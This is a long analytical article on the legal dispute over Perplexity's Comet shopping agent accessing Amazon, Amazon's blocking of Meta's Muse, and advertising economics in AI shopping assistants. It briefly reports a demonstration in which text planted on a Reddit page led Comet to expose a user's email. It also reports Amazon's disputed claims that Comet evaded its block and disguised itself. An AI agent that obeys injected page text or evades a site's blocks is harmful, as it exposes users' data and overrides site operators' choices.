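The cycle repeats until the towels are in the cart. Perplexity deletes the screenshots within 30 days, according to its appeal brief as described in PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The Assistant can't sign in to Amazon by itself, and it needs the customer's further approval before it buys anything.

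Perplexity's servers therefore receive information about the store only from the customer's browser. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". Much of the appeal depended on that concession.

### From the first warnings to the injunction

Amazon and Perplexity had already clashed before Comet existed. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said Perplexity had once placed orders through Amazon accounts it managed itself, which risked making returns difficult for customers. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop doing this and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed terms. Amazon complains that Perplexity then sent agents into customers' accounts without telling Amazon.

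PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. When Amazon objected in August 2025, a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity's marketing described it that way. After Comet got around Amazon's block that month, Amazon raised the matter twice in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and sued on 4 November.

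Amazon also alleged that Comet disguised itself by sending websites the same identifying line as Google's Chrome. This is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because many websites work badly with a browser they don't recognise. Compatibility would be a poor excuse if Perplexity changed the line after Amazon had used it to block Comet, but the two sides dispute whether Perplexity knowingly did so.

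Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt by Amazon to block its own customers. It told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in Amazon's store, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Amazon may well have sued to protect its advertising, but its legal claim could still be good, so the argument did little to answer the hacking charge.

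Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, after saying at the hearing that it was a close call. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Judge Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it, so Perplexity never had to stop Comet from using Amazon.

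Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and it used its members' Facebook accounts to send promotional messages to their friends. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that the members' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

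The judges in that case compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw the borrower out even though the friend gave permission to open the box. Amazon similarly argued that it could bar Comet from its site even if a customer had let Comet use their account.

### How the appeals court read the hacking law

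To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, did so without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The computer must also be "protected", which covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Judge Chesney had focused on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The appeals court went no further than the earlier question of whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

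The Ninth Circuit took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or database. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation. That word covers people and companies, but the court held that it does not cover software. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so the person who enters Amazon's computers must be either the customer or Perplexity.

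Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops". If only the customer were accessing the site, the shopping should continue without that connection.

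The court sided with Perplexity, reasoning that it is the customer who enters Amazon's servers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send back instructions, Smith wrote, but those activities "by themselves" do not amount to entering the servers.

The earlier cases were of limited use. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers, and nearly all of its reasoning was about permission. Perplexity preferred a 2022 case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a trial court had found no illegal access by a browser add-on that recorded what its users saw on Facebook. The Ninth Circuit didn't think that case fit either, because BrandTotal's add-on passively collected pages, whereas the Assistant clicks through them.

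The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor, even in a civil case. If Perplexity had broken the law by accessing Amazon's site, its customers might be accomplices, because they asked it to. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

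Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data. But it too applies to a "person" who causes the access, and the court again decided that person was the customer.

A company that copies Comet's design gets some protection from the ruling, and its customers have little reason to fear prosecution. The distinction between the customer's access and the company's is harder to defend on technical grounds.

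Educated Guesswork argues that Amazon's severed connection proves little, because Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer and the shopping would then continue without a connection to Perplexity. Amazon would presumably object just as much. But the blog also describes a case that favors Amazon, in which a company uses the browser on someone's computer as a relay and sends it commands the owner never asked for. Every request would still come from the owner's machine, yet most engineers would say the company was visiting the website.

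So the test has to depend on whose wishes the agent is carrying out as well as the route the data takes. The court left this possibility open by declining to say whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this a question of first impression, meaning no earlier court had decided it. The ruling binds federal trial courts in the nine western states of the Ninth Circuit, including Washington, where Amazon is based, and California, where Meta is based, but courts elsewhere can disagree.

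### Harm and the public interest

A company that wants a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair later, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's case weak on the last three.

Amazon argued that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that customers would think less of Amazon as a result. The court found this too abstract. It also doubted that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for the Assistant's mistakes.

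The evidence on security was also thin. Perplexity said that Amazon's expert had been unable to reproduce all the risks he described, and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of his examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon.com. Agentic browsers can still be attacked. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which text planted on a Reddit page led Comet to expose a user's email. But Amazon had difficulty connecting such attacks to harm in its own store.

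On the public interest, Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court had already found that the conduct was probably legal, and blocking such conduct rarely serves the public. The court did not hold that shoppers have a right to use any agent they like in any shop.

### The refusal to rehear and the amended complaint

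Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reported on 20 August. It wanted the full court to hear the case and called Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Amazon has the usual 90 days, until 9 December, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless it gets an extension.

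The lawsuit continued because the appeals court had ruled only on the temporary order. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

The accusation probably concerns how Perplexity's servers, the customer's browser and Amazon communicate, since the ruling depended on that. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, the ruling would lose its main factual support. Proof that the servers had steered the Assistant beyond customers' requests would also help Amazon, because the court left open the question of control.

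Amazon will need good new evidence, such as server records, to support this accusation, because its own expert had conceded that Perplexity's servers made no direct requests. The accusation is so far only Amazon's version of events. No response to it from Perplexity appears to have been reported, nor any later ruling in the case.

### Does the customer break the Conditions of Use?

As written, Amazon's terms forbid what Comet's users do. The terms require AI agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identified itself would still break the terms by opening a customer's account or placing an order.

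The August ruling didn't invalidate those terms, and the court wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the decision the same way. The footnote doesn't mean that every term is enforceable, or that any particular customer has broken one. US courts usually enforce online terms if the customer had clear notice of them and did something to accept them.

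Breaking a website's terms is not normally a crime. The Ninth Circuit held in 2012, in *United States v. Nosal*, that people do not violate the CFAA merely by ignoring a website's or an employer's rules on use. A customer realistically risks a warning or a closed account. Amazon could in theory sue its own customer for damages, but it would struggle to show that one household order had cost it anything.

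That makes the agent's maker the more attractive defendant. As a software maker, Perplexity never agreed to the Conditions of Use, and Amazon has acknowledged that they bind only its own users, according to PPC Land. But under California law, a company can be liable for inducing someone else to break a contract. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity knew about the terms, intentionally caused customers to break them, and harmed Amazon.

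Constantin describes both the amended complaint and the block on Muse as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. A claim for inducing a breach of contract would fit that change. Amazon could easily show that Perplexity knew the terms, because it had complained about them repeatedly. Perplexity's best reply would be that customers decide for themselves where to send the Assistant. The appeals court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of cases.

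A serious objection to letting this claim succeed is that websites would gain a great deal of control over the software people use to read them. Educated Guesswork points out that a website could use the same reasoning against ad blockers, by banning them in its terms and then suing any company whose browser includes one. A court could avoid that result by limiting the claim to agents that act inside password-protected accounts, where Amazon has a better reason to care what the software does.

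*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows how much contract claims can matter. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this probably didn't violate the CFAA. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment against hiQ. Unlike Perplexity, hiQ had itself accepted the site's user agreement.

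### May the retailer simply block the agent?

No court order currently stops Perplexity from trying to shop on Amazon, but Amazon is still free to look for Comet's visits and block them, as it did with Muse. Some headlines therefore overstated the ruling when they described it as letting Perplexity shop there.

Retailers don't normally need a court's permission to block a customer's agent. A shop can decide which software its servers respond to, much as it can decide whether to accept a particular payment app. Paying for an agent doesn't usually give the customer a right to use it in a given shop.

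The *hiQ* case is a partial exception. In 2017 a judge ordered LinkedIn to remove technical barriers keeping hiQ from public profiles, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order. LinkedIn's block threatened to destroy hiQ's business, and hiQ had a plausible claim that LinkedIn was wrongly interfering with its contracts with its own customers. An agent's maker could try the same argument against Amazon, but it would have a harder time because a shopping agent needs to use a customer's account, while hiQ collected pages that anyone could see without signing in.

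The freedom to block agents also has a practical limit. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, the CFAA probably doesn't stop Perplexity from updating Comet to get around a barrier. Amazon can block the new version, and Perplexity can update it again. A contract claim would be Amazon's best chance of ending that cycle in court. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) is rightly cautious in describing the ruling as potentially giving AI developers "a measure of protection".

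### Would the ruling protect Meta?

If Muse's browser ran on the customer's own phone or laptop, and Meta's servers only received screenshots and returned instructions, Muse would closely resemble Comet. The ruling would then give Meta a strong defence, and Amazon would have to show that Meta controlled the agent more closely than Perplexity controlled the Assistant.

But Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta can't argue, as Perplexity did, that its servers never contact Amazon's. The argument about the severed connection is also much stronger for Amazon here, because Muse can keep shopping even if the customer's phone loses its signal halfway through a purchase.

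Meta could still reasonably argue that its virtual machine only connects the customer to the store. The customer chose the shop, asked for the product and supplied the login, and the machine is reserved for that customer. Many people already work on rented computers in data centres, and when one of them visits a website, nobody would normally say that the data centre's owner had visited it.

Courts have reached mixed results on a similar problem in copyright law. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when Cablevision's customers recorded programmes on machines in the cable company's data centre, the customers made the copies, not Cablevision. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television through a tiny antenna assigned to each viewer, was itself performing the programmes. Neither decision governs CFAA claims, but they suggest that giving each customer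 a separate machine helps a company's argument and may not be enough to win the case.

Control of the machine would probably matter most. Meta writes the software, maintains the machine and is technically able to look inside it. Its planned "Confidential VM" would lock Meta out, which would make it easier to present the machine as the customer's own, but Meta would still supply the model that chooses each step.

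Even if Meta lost on access, Amazon would still have to prove the other parts of its claim, including the lack of authorisation and the $5,000 loss. *Power Ventures* would help Amazon on authorisation, because Meta refused Amazon's request to take the store out of Muse. The loss might also be easy to show, because in the Perplexity case Judge Chesney counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet towards the loss.

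The rule of lenity would still favour Meta if the law was unclear, but Amazon would have a noticeably better hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. Amazon may not need that claim, because Muse is probably easier to block than Comet.

### Can a dominant shop refuse rival agents?

Perplexity attacked the injunction on appeal by arguing that Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A company that wanted to force Amazon to admit its agent would need a full competition claim, and US law makes such a claim difficult.

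The most promising precedent is the government's case against Microsoft. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing Netscape, an early web browser. Netscape threatened Microsoft, even though it wasn't a rival operating system, because programs that ran in a browser might one day make the choice of operating system unimportant. A shopping agent could threaten Amazon in a similar way, since a customer who asks Muse for dog food may stop caring which shop it comes from.

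But Microsoft had mostly restricted other companies, such as computer makers that wanted to install Netscape. Amazon is refusing access to its own store, and American courts are far more reluctant to interfere with that. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its competitors.

The Ninth Circuit summarised a narrow exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). It applies when a dominant company ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement with a rival, offers the same product to other customers, and has no conceivable reason except to give up money now in order to drive the rival out. Amazon never agreed to let Comet or Muse shop in its store, so it had no arrangement to end. Turning away an agent that brings paying customers does look like giving up money, but Amazon can cite security, returns and its customers' experience as other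 reasons. Those reasons could count even if a court didn't find them wholly convincing.

A claimant would also have to prove that Amazon is dominant. Common estimates put its share of US online retail at around 40%, and courts in the Ninth Circuit generally look for about 65% before presuming monopoly power. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it punished sellers who charged less elsewhere and pressed sellers to use its warehouses. They have argued for a narrower market of "online superstores", in which Amazon's share is larger. The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027. A finding that Amazon has a monopoly would make a later claim about AI agents easier to bring, although this case is not about them.

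European law gives an excluded agent better arguments. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has built a platform for other companies' apps may break competition law by refusing an app, even if the app could survive without the platform. The company can still refuse an app that would endanger the platform's security. Amazon would say it built its store for shoppers and sellers and never offered it as a platform for agents. An agent's maker would reply that the agent is the shopper's way of visiting the store.

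The EU's Digital Markets Act might help agents in a more limited way. In 2023, the European Commission named Amazon's marketplace as a service covered by the Act. The Act lets customers authorise another company to receive a continuous feed of the data they generate there. An agent could perhaps use this to obtain a customer's past orders without the customer's password, but it would not obviously gain the right to place a new order.

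In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rules for WhatsApp, which restricted other companies' AI chatbots, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those rules while it investigated. The comparison with Amazon is imperfect because that dispute concerned access to people through a messaging service rather than purchases from a shop. Still, it weakens any argument by Meta that a large platform must always admit a competitor's agent. For now, Muse is also available only in the United States, where the law is much more favorable to Amazon.

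## What does Amazon gain when customers use its own agent?

When customers shop through Alexa for Shopping, Amazon may sell them more, and it can place adverts in the conversation. It also learns what they want in their own words, and it sells the technology to other retailers. Outside agents probably threaten the advertising gain most, because they can complete a purchase without showing anyone an advert. Amazon has published figures on spending, but they don't show that the assistant makes people spend more.

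### Sales, and the October figures

An assistant can prevent a lost sale by answering a customer's question, such as whether a filter fits a particular vacuum cleaner. It can also suggest a second product or remind a customer to reorder. Amazon then earns a margin on its own stock, or a commission of roughly 8% to 15% on most goods from independent sellers. Amazon may also save on customer service, because the assistant now answers questions about charges and refunds.

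Andy Jassy gave investors new figures on Amazon's earnings call of 29 October 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). The table also includes one figure that Amazon gave customers about agentic features.

| Amazon's figure | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 million customers in twelve months | People who used the assistant, presumably at least once | How often they used it, and whether they bought anything |
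| Interactions up 570% in a year | Exchanges with the assistant, now 6.7 times as many | The starting number, and what counts as one interaction |
| US users spend 50% more per order | The average size of an order | The number of orders, returns, and what the same people spent before |
| Use of agentic features up more than eightfold since January | Use of features that take actions for the customer | The starting number, and how many of the actions were purchases |

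Many of the 400 million must have used the assistant while it was still called Rufus, since Alexa for Shopping was less than five months old when the twelve months ended. But the audience has clearly grown. Amazon had reported 250 million users a year earlier, and Wassel (2026), in *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping*, put the number above 350 million by the end of July.

Wassel also reported that active users nearly doubled in the second quarter from a year earlier, while interactions rose about fivefold. The average active user therefore had at least two and a half times as many interactions. Some of that increase may come from people finding the assistant useful, but some probably comes from the May redesign, which let the main search bar pass questions to the assistant. A customer who types the same question as last year may now be counted as interacting with the assistant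 without having chosen to use an AI agent.

The eightfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting figure. If customers used an agentic feature in 1 of every 1,000 shopping trips in January (an invented number), they would now do so in 8 of every 1,000. Amazon also kept adding features during the year, so customers had more to use.

### Does the assistant make people spend more?

The 50% gap is between people who use the assistant and people who don't, and the two groups probably differed before the assistant existed. Someone furnishing a house has more questions than someone buying batteries, and places bigger orders.

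Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon has 1,000 customers who each place one order. Half always spend $80 and half always spend $40, whether or not they use the assistant. The bigger spenders like the assistant more.

| | Customers who spend $80 | Customers who spend $40 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 400 | 100 | $72 |
| Don't use it | 100 | 400 | $48 |

Users spend 50% more per order than non-users, exactly as in Amazon's figure, yet the assistant hasn't changed what anyone spends.

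The figure could also rise because customers combine their orders. A customer who used to place two $30 orders might ask the assistant for everything at once and place one $60 order. Spending per order would double while total spending stayed the same. Amazon would still gain a little, because one delivery usually costs less than two.

A randomised experiment would separate these explanations. Amazon would randomly assign customers to two groups, offer the assistant to one and hide it from the other for several months, then compare each group's total spending. The comparison should include people in the first group who ignored the assistant, because leaving them out would bring back the original problem.

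In the invented example, both groups would average $60 per order, and the 50% gap would disappear. If the assistant made its users spend 10% more, the group with the assistant would average $63.60. Only half of that group used the assistant, so the $3.60 difference works out to $7.20 per user, which is 10% of $72. The experiment would measure the true effect, even though a simple comparison of users with non-users would show a 65% gap.

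Online retailers often run experiments like this, so Amazon may already know the answer, but it doesn't appear to have published one. If Amazon chose customers at random for the invitation-only launch of text shopping, it could also compare them with customers it hadn't yet invited.

Amazon made a bolder claim in October 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*, Jassy said Rufus was on track for more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. Incremental sales are the right thing to measure, but Amazon didn't publicly explain how it calculated the figure. It comes to $40 a year for each of the 250 million users Amazon reported at the time, which is believable.

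Jassy said in the same remarks that customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. This has the same weakness as the 50% figure, because people who ask whether a coat runs small are often already close to buying it.

None of these figures includes the cost of running the assistant. A language model uses far more computing power than an ordinary search, and Amazon doesn't charge for the service, so even a real increase in sales could add less profit than it appears to.

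### What customers reveal when they ask

A person who searches for "lamp" tells Amazon very little. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), a customer tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their kid's room. Amazon learns that the customer has a child, wants the lamp for the child's room, and hasn't settled on a model.

A retailer normally has to guess what people want from their clicks and searches, but customers tell a shopping agent what they want. Search Engine Land's *Amazon turns Alexa into a shopping agent — and an advertising platform* describes this as the core of Amazon's pitch to advertisers. The same requests could help Amazon decide what to stock. If thousands of people asked for a quiet blender under $50 and then bought nothing, that would strongly suggest the store lacked a good one. Texting could add to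 this information, since customers can text a need before they have a product in mind.

If the customer asks Muse for the lamp instead, Meta receives the customer's explanation. Amazon would see which pages Muse opened, what it bought and the delivery address, but it wouldn't learn why the customer wanted that lamp or which lamps Muse had rejected at other shops. The research firm EMARKETER has warned that purchases through outside agents could limit Amazon's access to customer data, a major selling point of its adverts.

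### Selling the agent to other retailers

In May 2026, the month it launched Alexa for Shopping, Amazon began offering other retailers a version of the technology called Agentic Shopping Assistant on AWS (Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing division). Cawley (2026), in *Amazon Launches Agentic Shopping Assistant to Help Retailers*, explains that a retailer can adapt it to its own catalogue and customers. The assistant recommends products on cards that show pictures and prices, with buttons for quick replies.

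A retailer has to be an AWS customer and negotiate a private offer, so there is no public price to use in estimating Amazon's income. Amazon could earn money from the software and the computing power needed to run it. It would also recover some of the cost of developing an assistant it needed anyway.

AWS, Amazon's most profitable division, earned $17.8 billion of the company's $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Fees for a shopping assistant would have to be very large to make a visible difference to those totals. Retailers may also hesitate to let a competitor supply their shopping assistants, although many of Amazon's competitors already rent its servers.

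Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was selling services to Meta while Amazon was blocking Meta's agent. Meta was among the companies that signed new AWS agreements around that time.

### How paid placement works in the assistants

Brands can bid to have their products appear prominently in ordinary Amazon search results. These products carry a "Sponsored" label, and the brand typically pays when a shopper clicks on one. Amazon now places adverts in its assistants too. According to Amazon Ads, existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping.

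A sponsored product can therefore appear among the assistant's suggestions. Someone who asks for help choosing a tent might see several models, including one from a brand that paid for the placement.

Sponsored prompts, by contrast, are suggested questions that appear in search results or on a product page. Tapping one opens a conversation with Alexa for Shopping about the product or brand. PYMNTS's *Rufus and Sparky Turn Amazon and Walmart Into Holiday Rivals* reported that Amazon introduced them for Rufus on 18 November 2025. Amazon Ads describes a prompt as a virtual product expert. A shopper might reasonably expect an expert to mention a better product from another brand, which the advertiser wouldn't want.

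Alexa+ also shows adverts. If a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras", the results can include a sponsored camera, which the customer can ask about or tell Alexa to add to the cart. Amazon automatically enrols advertisers with sponsored campaigns here too. On some Echo Show devices, a request for film recommendations can also bring up sponsored titles to rent or buy.

The newest format lets customers buy without leaving the advert. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) announced it on 23 June, for Echo Show devices only. Its first advertisers were the pizza chain Papa Johns and three musicians, including Beck. In Amazon's example, a customer asks for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees a Papa Johns advert. Alexa offers a large pepperoni pizza, based on the customer's favourite topping from earlier conversations, and places the order.

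That example depends on the same memory that makes the assistant useful. Remembering the customer's favourite topping can save them time, but it can also make an advert much harder to turn down. The customer had asked for ideas and might have been just as happy with another restaurant.

Amazon has published two figures on how well prompts perform:

- **Continued conversations.** Nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt go on talking about that brand. The figure leaves out everyone who ignored the prompt, and it doesn't show whether the people who continued bought anything.
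- **Conversions.** Adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands advert, which promotes a brand rather than a single product, increases conversions by 6%. If that is a relative increase in purchases, an advert that used to produce 100 sales would now produce 106.

The second figure is more useful if Amazon measured it with a randomised test, but Amazon doesn't say whether it did. Even then, we wouldn't know where the six extra sales came from. If those customers would otherwise have bought a rival brand from Amazon, the advertiser gained and Amazon's total sales stayed about the same. In that case, Amazon would benefit mainly because brands would pay more for adverts that work.

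### Will the text replies carry adverts?

Rijo noted that Amazon has not said whether its text replies will carry adverts. The text service uses the same agent that already shows sponsored products in the app, so adding them to texts would probably be technically easy.

A paid place in a text could be very valuable. If a reply names three products and one is sponsored, the sponsored product is a third of the customer's choices. This would also be worse for the customer than an advert on a search page, which is easy to scroll past.

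Amazon has a reason to avoid poor suggestions at first, since they could drive people away from a new service. It may be more tempted to make them later. In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the FTC alleged that the company had increased the number of irrelevant adverts in its search results because it earned more from them than it lost in sales. Amazon is fighting the case.

No US disclosure rule appears to deal specifically with adverts in an AI agent's text messages, but the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceptive business practices still applies. The FTC has explained how it interprets that ban in similar cases. In a 2013 letter, it told search companies, including specialised shopping sites, to make paid results easy to distinguish from unpaid ones. For voice search, it called for a spoken disclosure that people could hear and understand. In a 2015 policy statement, the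 FTC said that an advert's format can mislead people even when every claim about the product is true.

Neither document is binding law, but together they suggest that Amazon would need to put the word "Sponsored" beside the product in the text message, before the customer agrees to buy it. A label behind a link, or in terms the customer accepted weeks earlier, would be much weaker.

The hardest case is a request that lets the agent pick the product, such as "dog food, you choose". If a brand's payment influenced the agent's choice, a disclosure in the receipt would come too late to help. Amazon would have to disclose the payment in the confirmation message or keep paid placement out of purchases that the agent chooses. European law is more explicit. Since 2022 it has banned undisclosed payments for higher placement in consumers' search results, though it doesn't apply to Amazon's US-only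 text service.

### What an outside agent leaves out

A customer searching for running shoes on Amazon.com would see several sponsored pairs before the rest, and might click on one. If Muse runs the same search, its browser may load the same sponsored pairs, but the customer sees only Muse's summary, so the brands have little reason to pay for those placements.

Using adverts to influence the agent itself seems unpromising, because the "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product in the mock-shop experiment. A brand might also pay for an agent's click without gaining any human attention. If Amazon gave Muse a direct connection to its catalogue, the results might contain no adverts unless the two companies agreed to include them.

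The consultancy McKinsey advises companies that sell such advertising. Its *Rewiring Advertising* describes a purchase made entirely through an agent, in which "the shelf was full, but no one walked down the aisle", meaning that no shopper saw the retailer's adverts.

Amazon would still make the sale and earn its margin or commission. Whether that is enough depends on how much of its profit comes from advertising. Amazon doesn't disclose that, but its advertising revenue gives a rough idea. It took $19.6 billion from advertising in the third quarter, according to *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026). The two divisions that contain its stores, North America and International, had a combined operating income of $10.3 billion, including the profit from adverts.

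If all the advertising revenue had disappeared and the costs had stayed the same, those divisions would have lost about $9.3 billion. This exaggerates the danger, because some costs would disappear along with the adverts, and some of the revenue comes from adverts on Prime Video and other websites, which a shopping agent doesn't affect. An extra order from Muse could also be profitable by itself, since Amazon has already paid for the warehouses. But the comparison explains why Amazon might turn away a paying customer's agent.

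Amazon and Walmart have the most to lose because they hold a combined 88% of the $74.4 billion US market for advertising sold by retailers, according to EMARKETER projections cited in *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026).

### Did Amazon block Muse to protect its adverts?

Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter, less than analysts had forecast and the slowest rate in nearly four years. Amazon had blocked Muse ten days before the quarter ended, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

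That connection is very unlikely, because Muse was in Amazon's store for only 12 days of the 92-day quarter. Jassy told investors that outside agents had not caused the slowdown, and that few customers were shopping with them because the experience was "still not great". He has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but the dates support his claim about the slowdown.

Amazon's own explanation is that the Prime Day sale mostly took place in June this year instead of July. That moved advertising from the third quarter into the second, when growth jumped to 26%. Adding the two quarters together removes most of the effect of the move. Rijo gives revenue of $19.81 billion and $19.64 billion for this year's quarters, against $15.69 billion and $17.70 billion a year earlier:

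(19.81 + 19.64) / (15.69 + 17.70) − 1 ≈ 18%

The combined figure is nearly 19% after adjusting for exchange rates. Growth on the same basis was 22% in each of the four quarters to March, so Prime Day accounts for most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. Amazon also mentioned "a couple other timing factors", which may explain the rest. It expects growth in the high teens in the last quarter of the year, which is close to the combined figure but still below 22%.

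The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that Amazon blocked Muse to protect its adverts. But Amazon could still have worried about losing money later, even if it hadn't lost any yet. EMARKETER forecast that AI platforms would account for only 1.5% of US online retail sales in 2026. Sunil cites an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley that shopping agents could handle 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030.

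Amazon earned $78.0 billion from advertising over the past twelve months. If agents that display no adverts handled 10% to 20% of the shopping behind that revenue, Amazon could lose roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because some of those agents may be the retailers' own, and brands might bid more to reach the people who still look at the page. It also applies an American forecast to Amazon's worldwide revenue.

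Dan Marc, who runs the retail advertising company Footprints AI, told Reuters that he expects Amazon and Walmart to sign their largest advertisers to multi-year contracts and offer bigger discounts. Such contracts, if they happen, would be a sign that Amazon takes the threat seriously.

Investors are watching Muse for the same reason. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, is among those who see Muse as a test for Amazon. An analyst's view can't establish why Amazon blocked Muse, but it does mean Amazon's executives had to answer questions about outside agents and advertising.

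Jassy's earlier remarks are better evidence. In October 2025, almost a year before Muse launched, after complaining about outside agents' errors, he said Amazon needed to improve the experience and "have the right exchange of value", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. Better agents would fix the errors, but the "exchange of value" sounds like a commercial condition, which fits later reports that advertising was a sticking point in the talks with Meta.

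Advertising was therefore probably one of Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse, alongside the security concerns it gave in public. Jassy seems open to letting some outside agents in eventually. He told investors in October that Amazon expected to work with "horizontal agents", which shop across many stores, but that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent customers used to shop at Amazon. Amazon could then accept some orders from outside agents while most customers still shopped where it could show them adverts.

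## Do other retailers let outside agents in, and do shoppers use them?

Many retailers let outside agents in, though usually under conditions the retailers set. Walmart, Target and Etsy work with OpenAI or Google, and Shopify has opened its checkout to agents, while eBay has joined Amazon in restricting them. Shoppers often ask an AI for advice but rarely let an agent place the order. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that agents placed about $20 million of orders through the payments company Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion of payments over the same days in 2025.

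### Four ways to treat an outside agent

| Policy | What the agent can do | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Use the shop's ordinary website and checkout | Shopify |
| Agreed standard | Send orders to the shop's computers in a fixed format | Shops that support OpenAI's or Google's standard, which Walmart, Target and Etsy helped Google develop |
| Shopping inside an AI company's app | Help the customer buy without leaving the chat | Walmart and Target in ChatGPT |
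| Ban | Nothing, or only browse | Amazon and, for orders that no person reviews, eBay |

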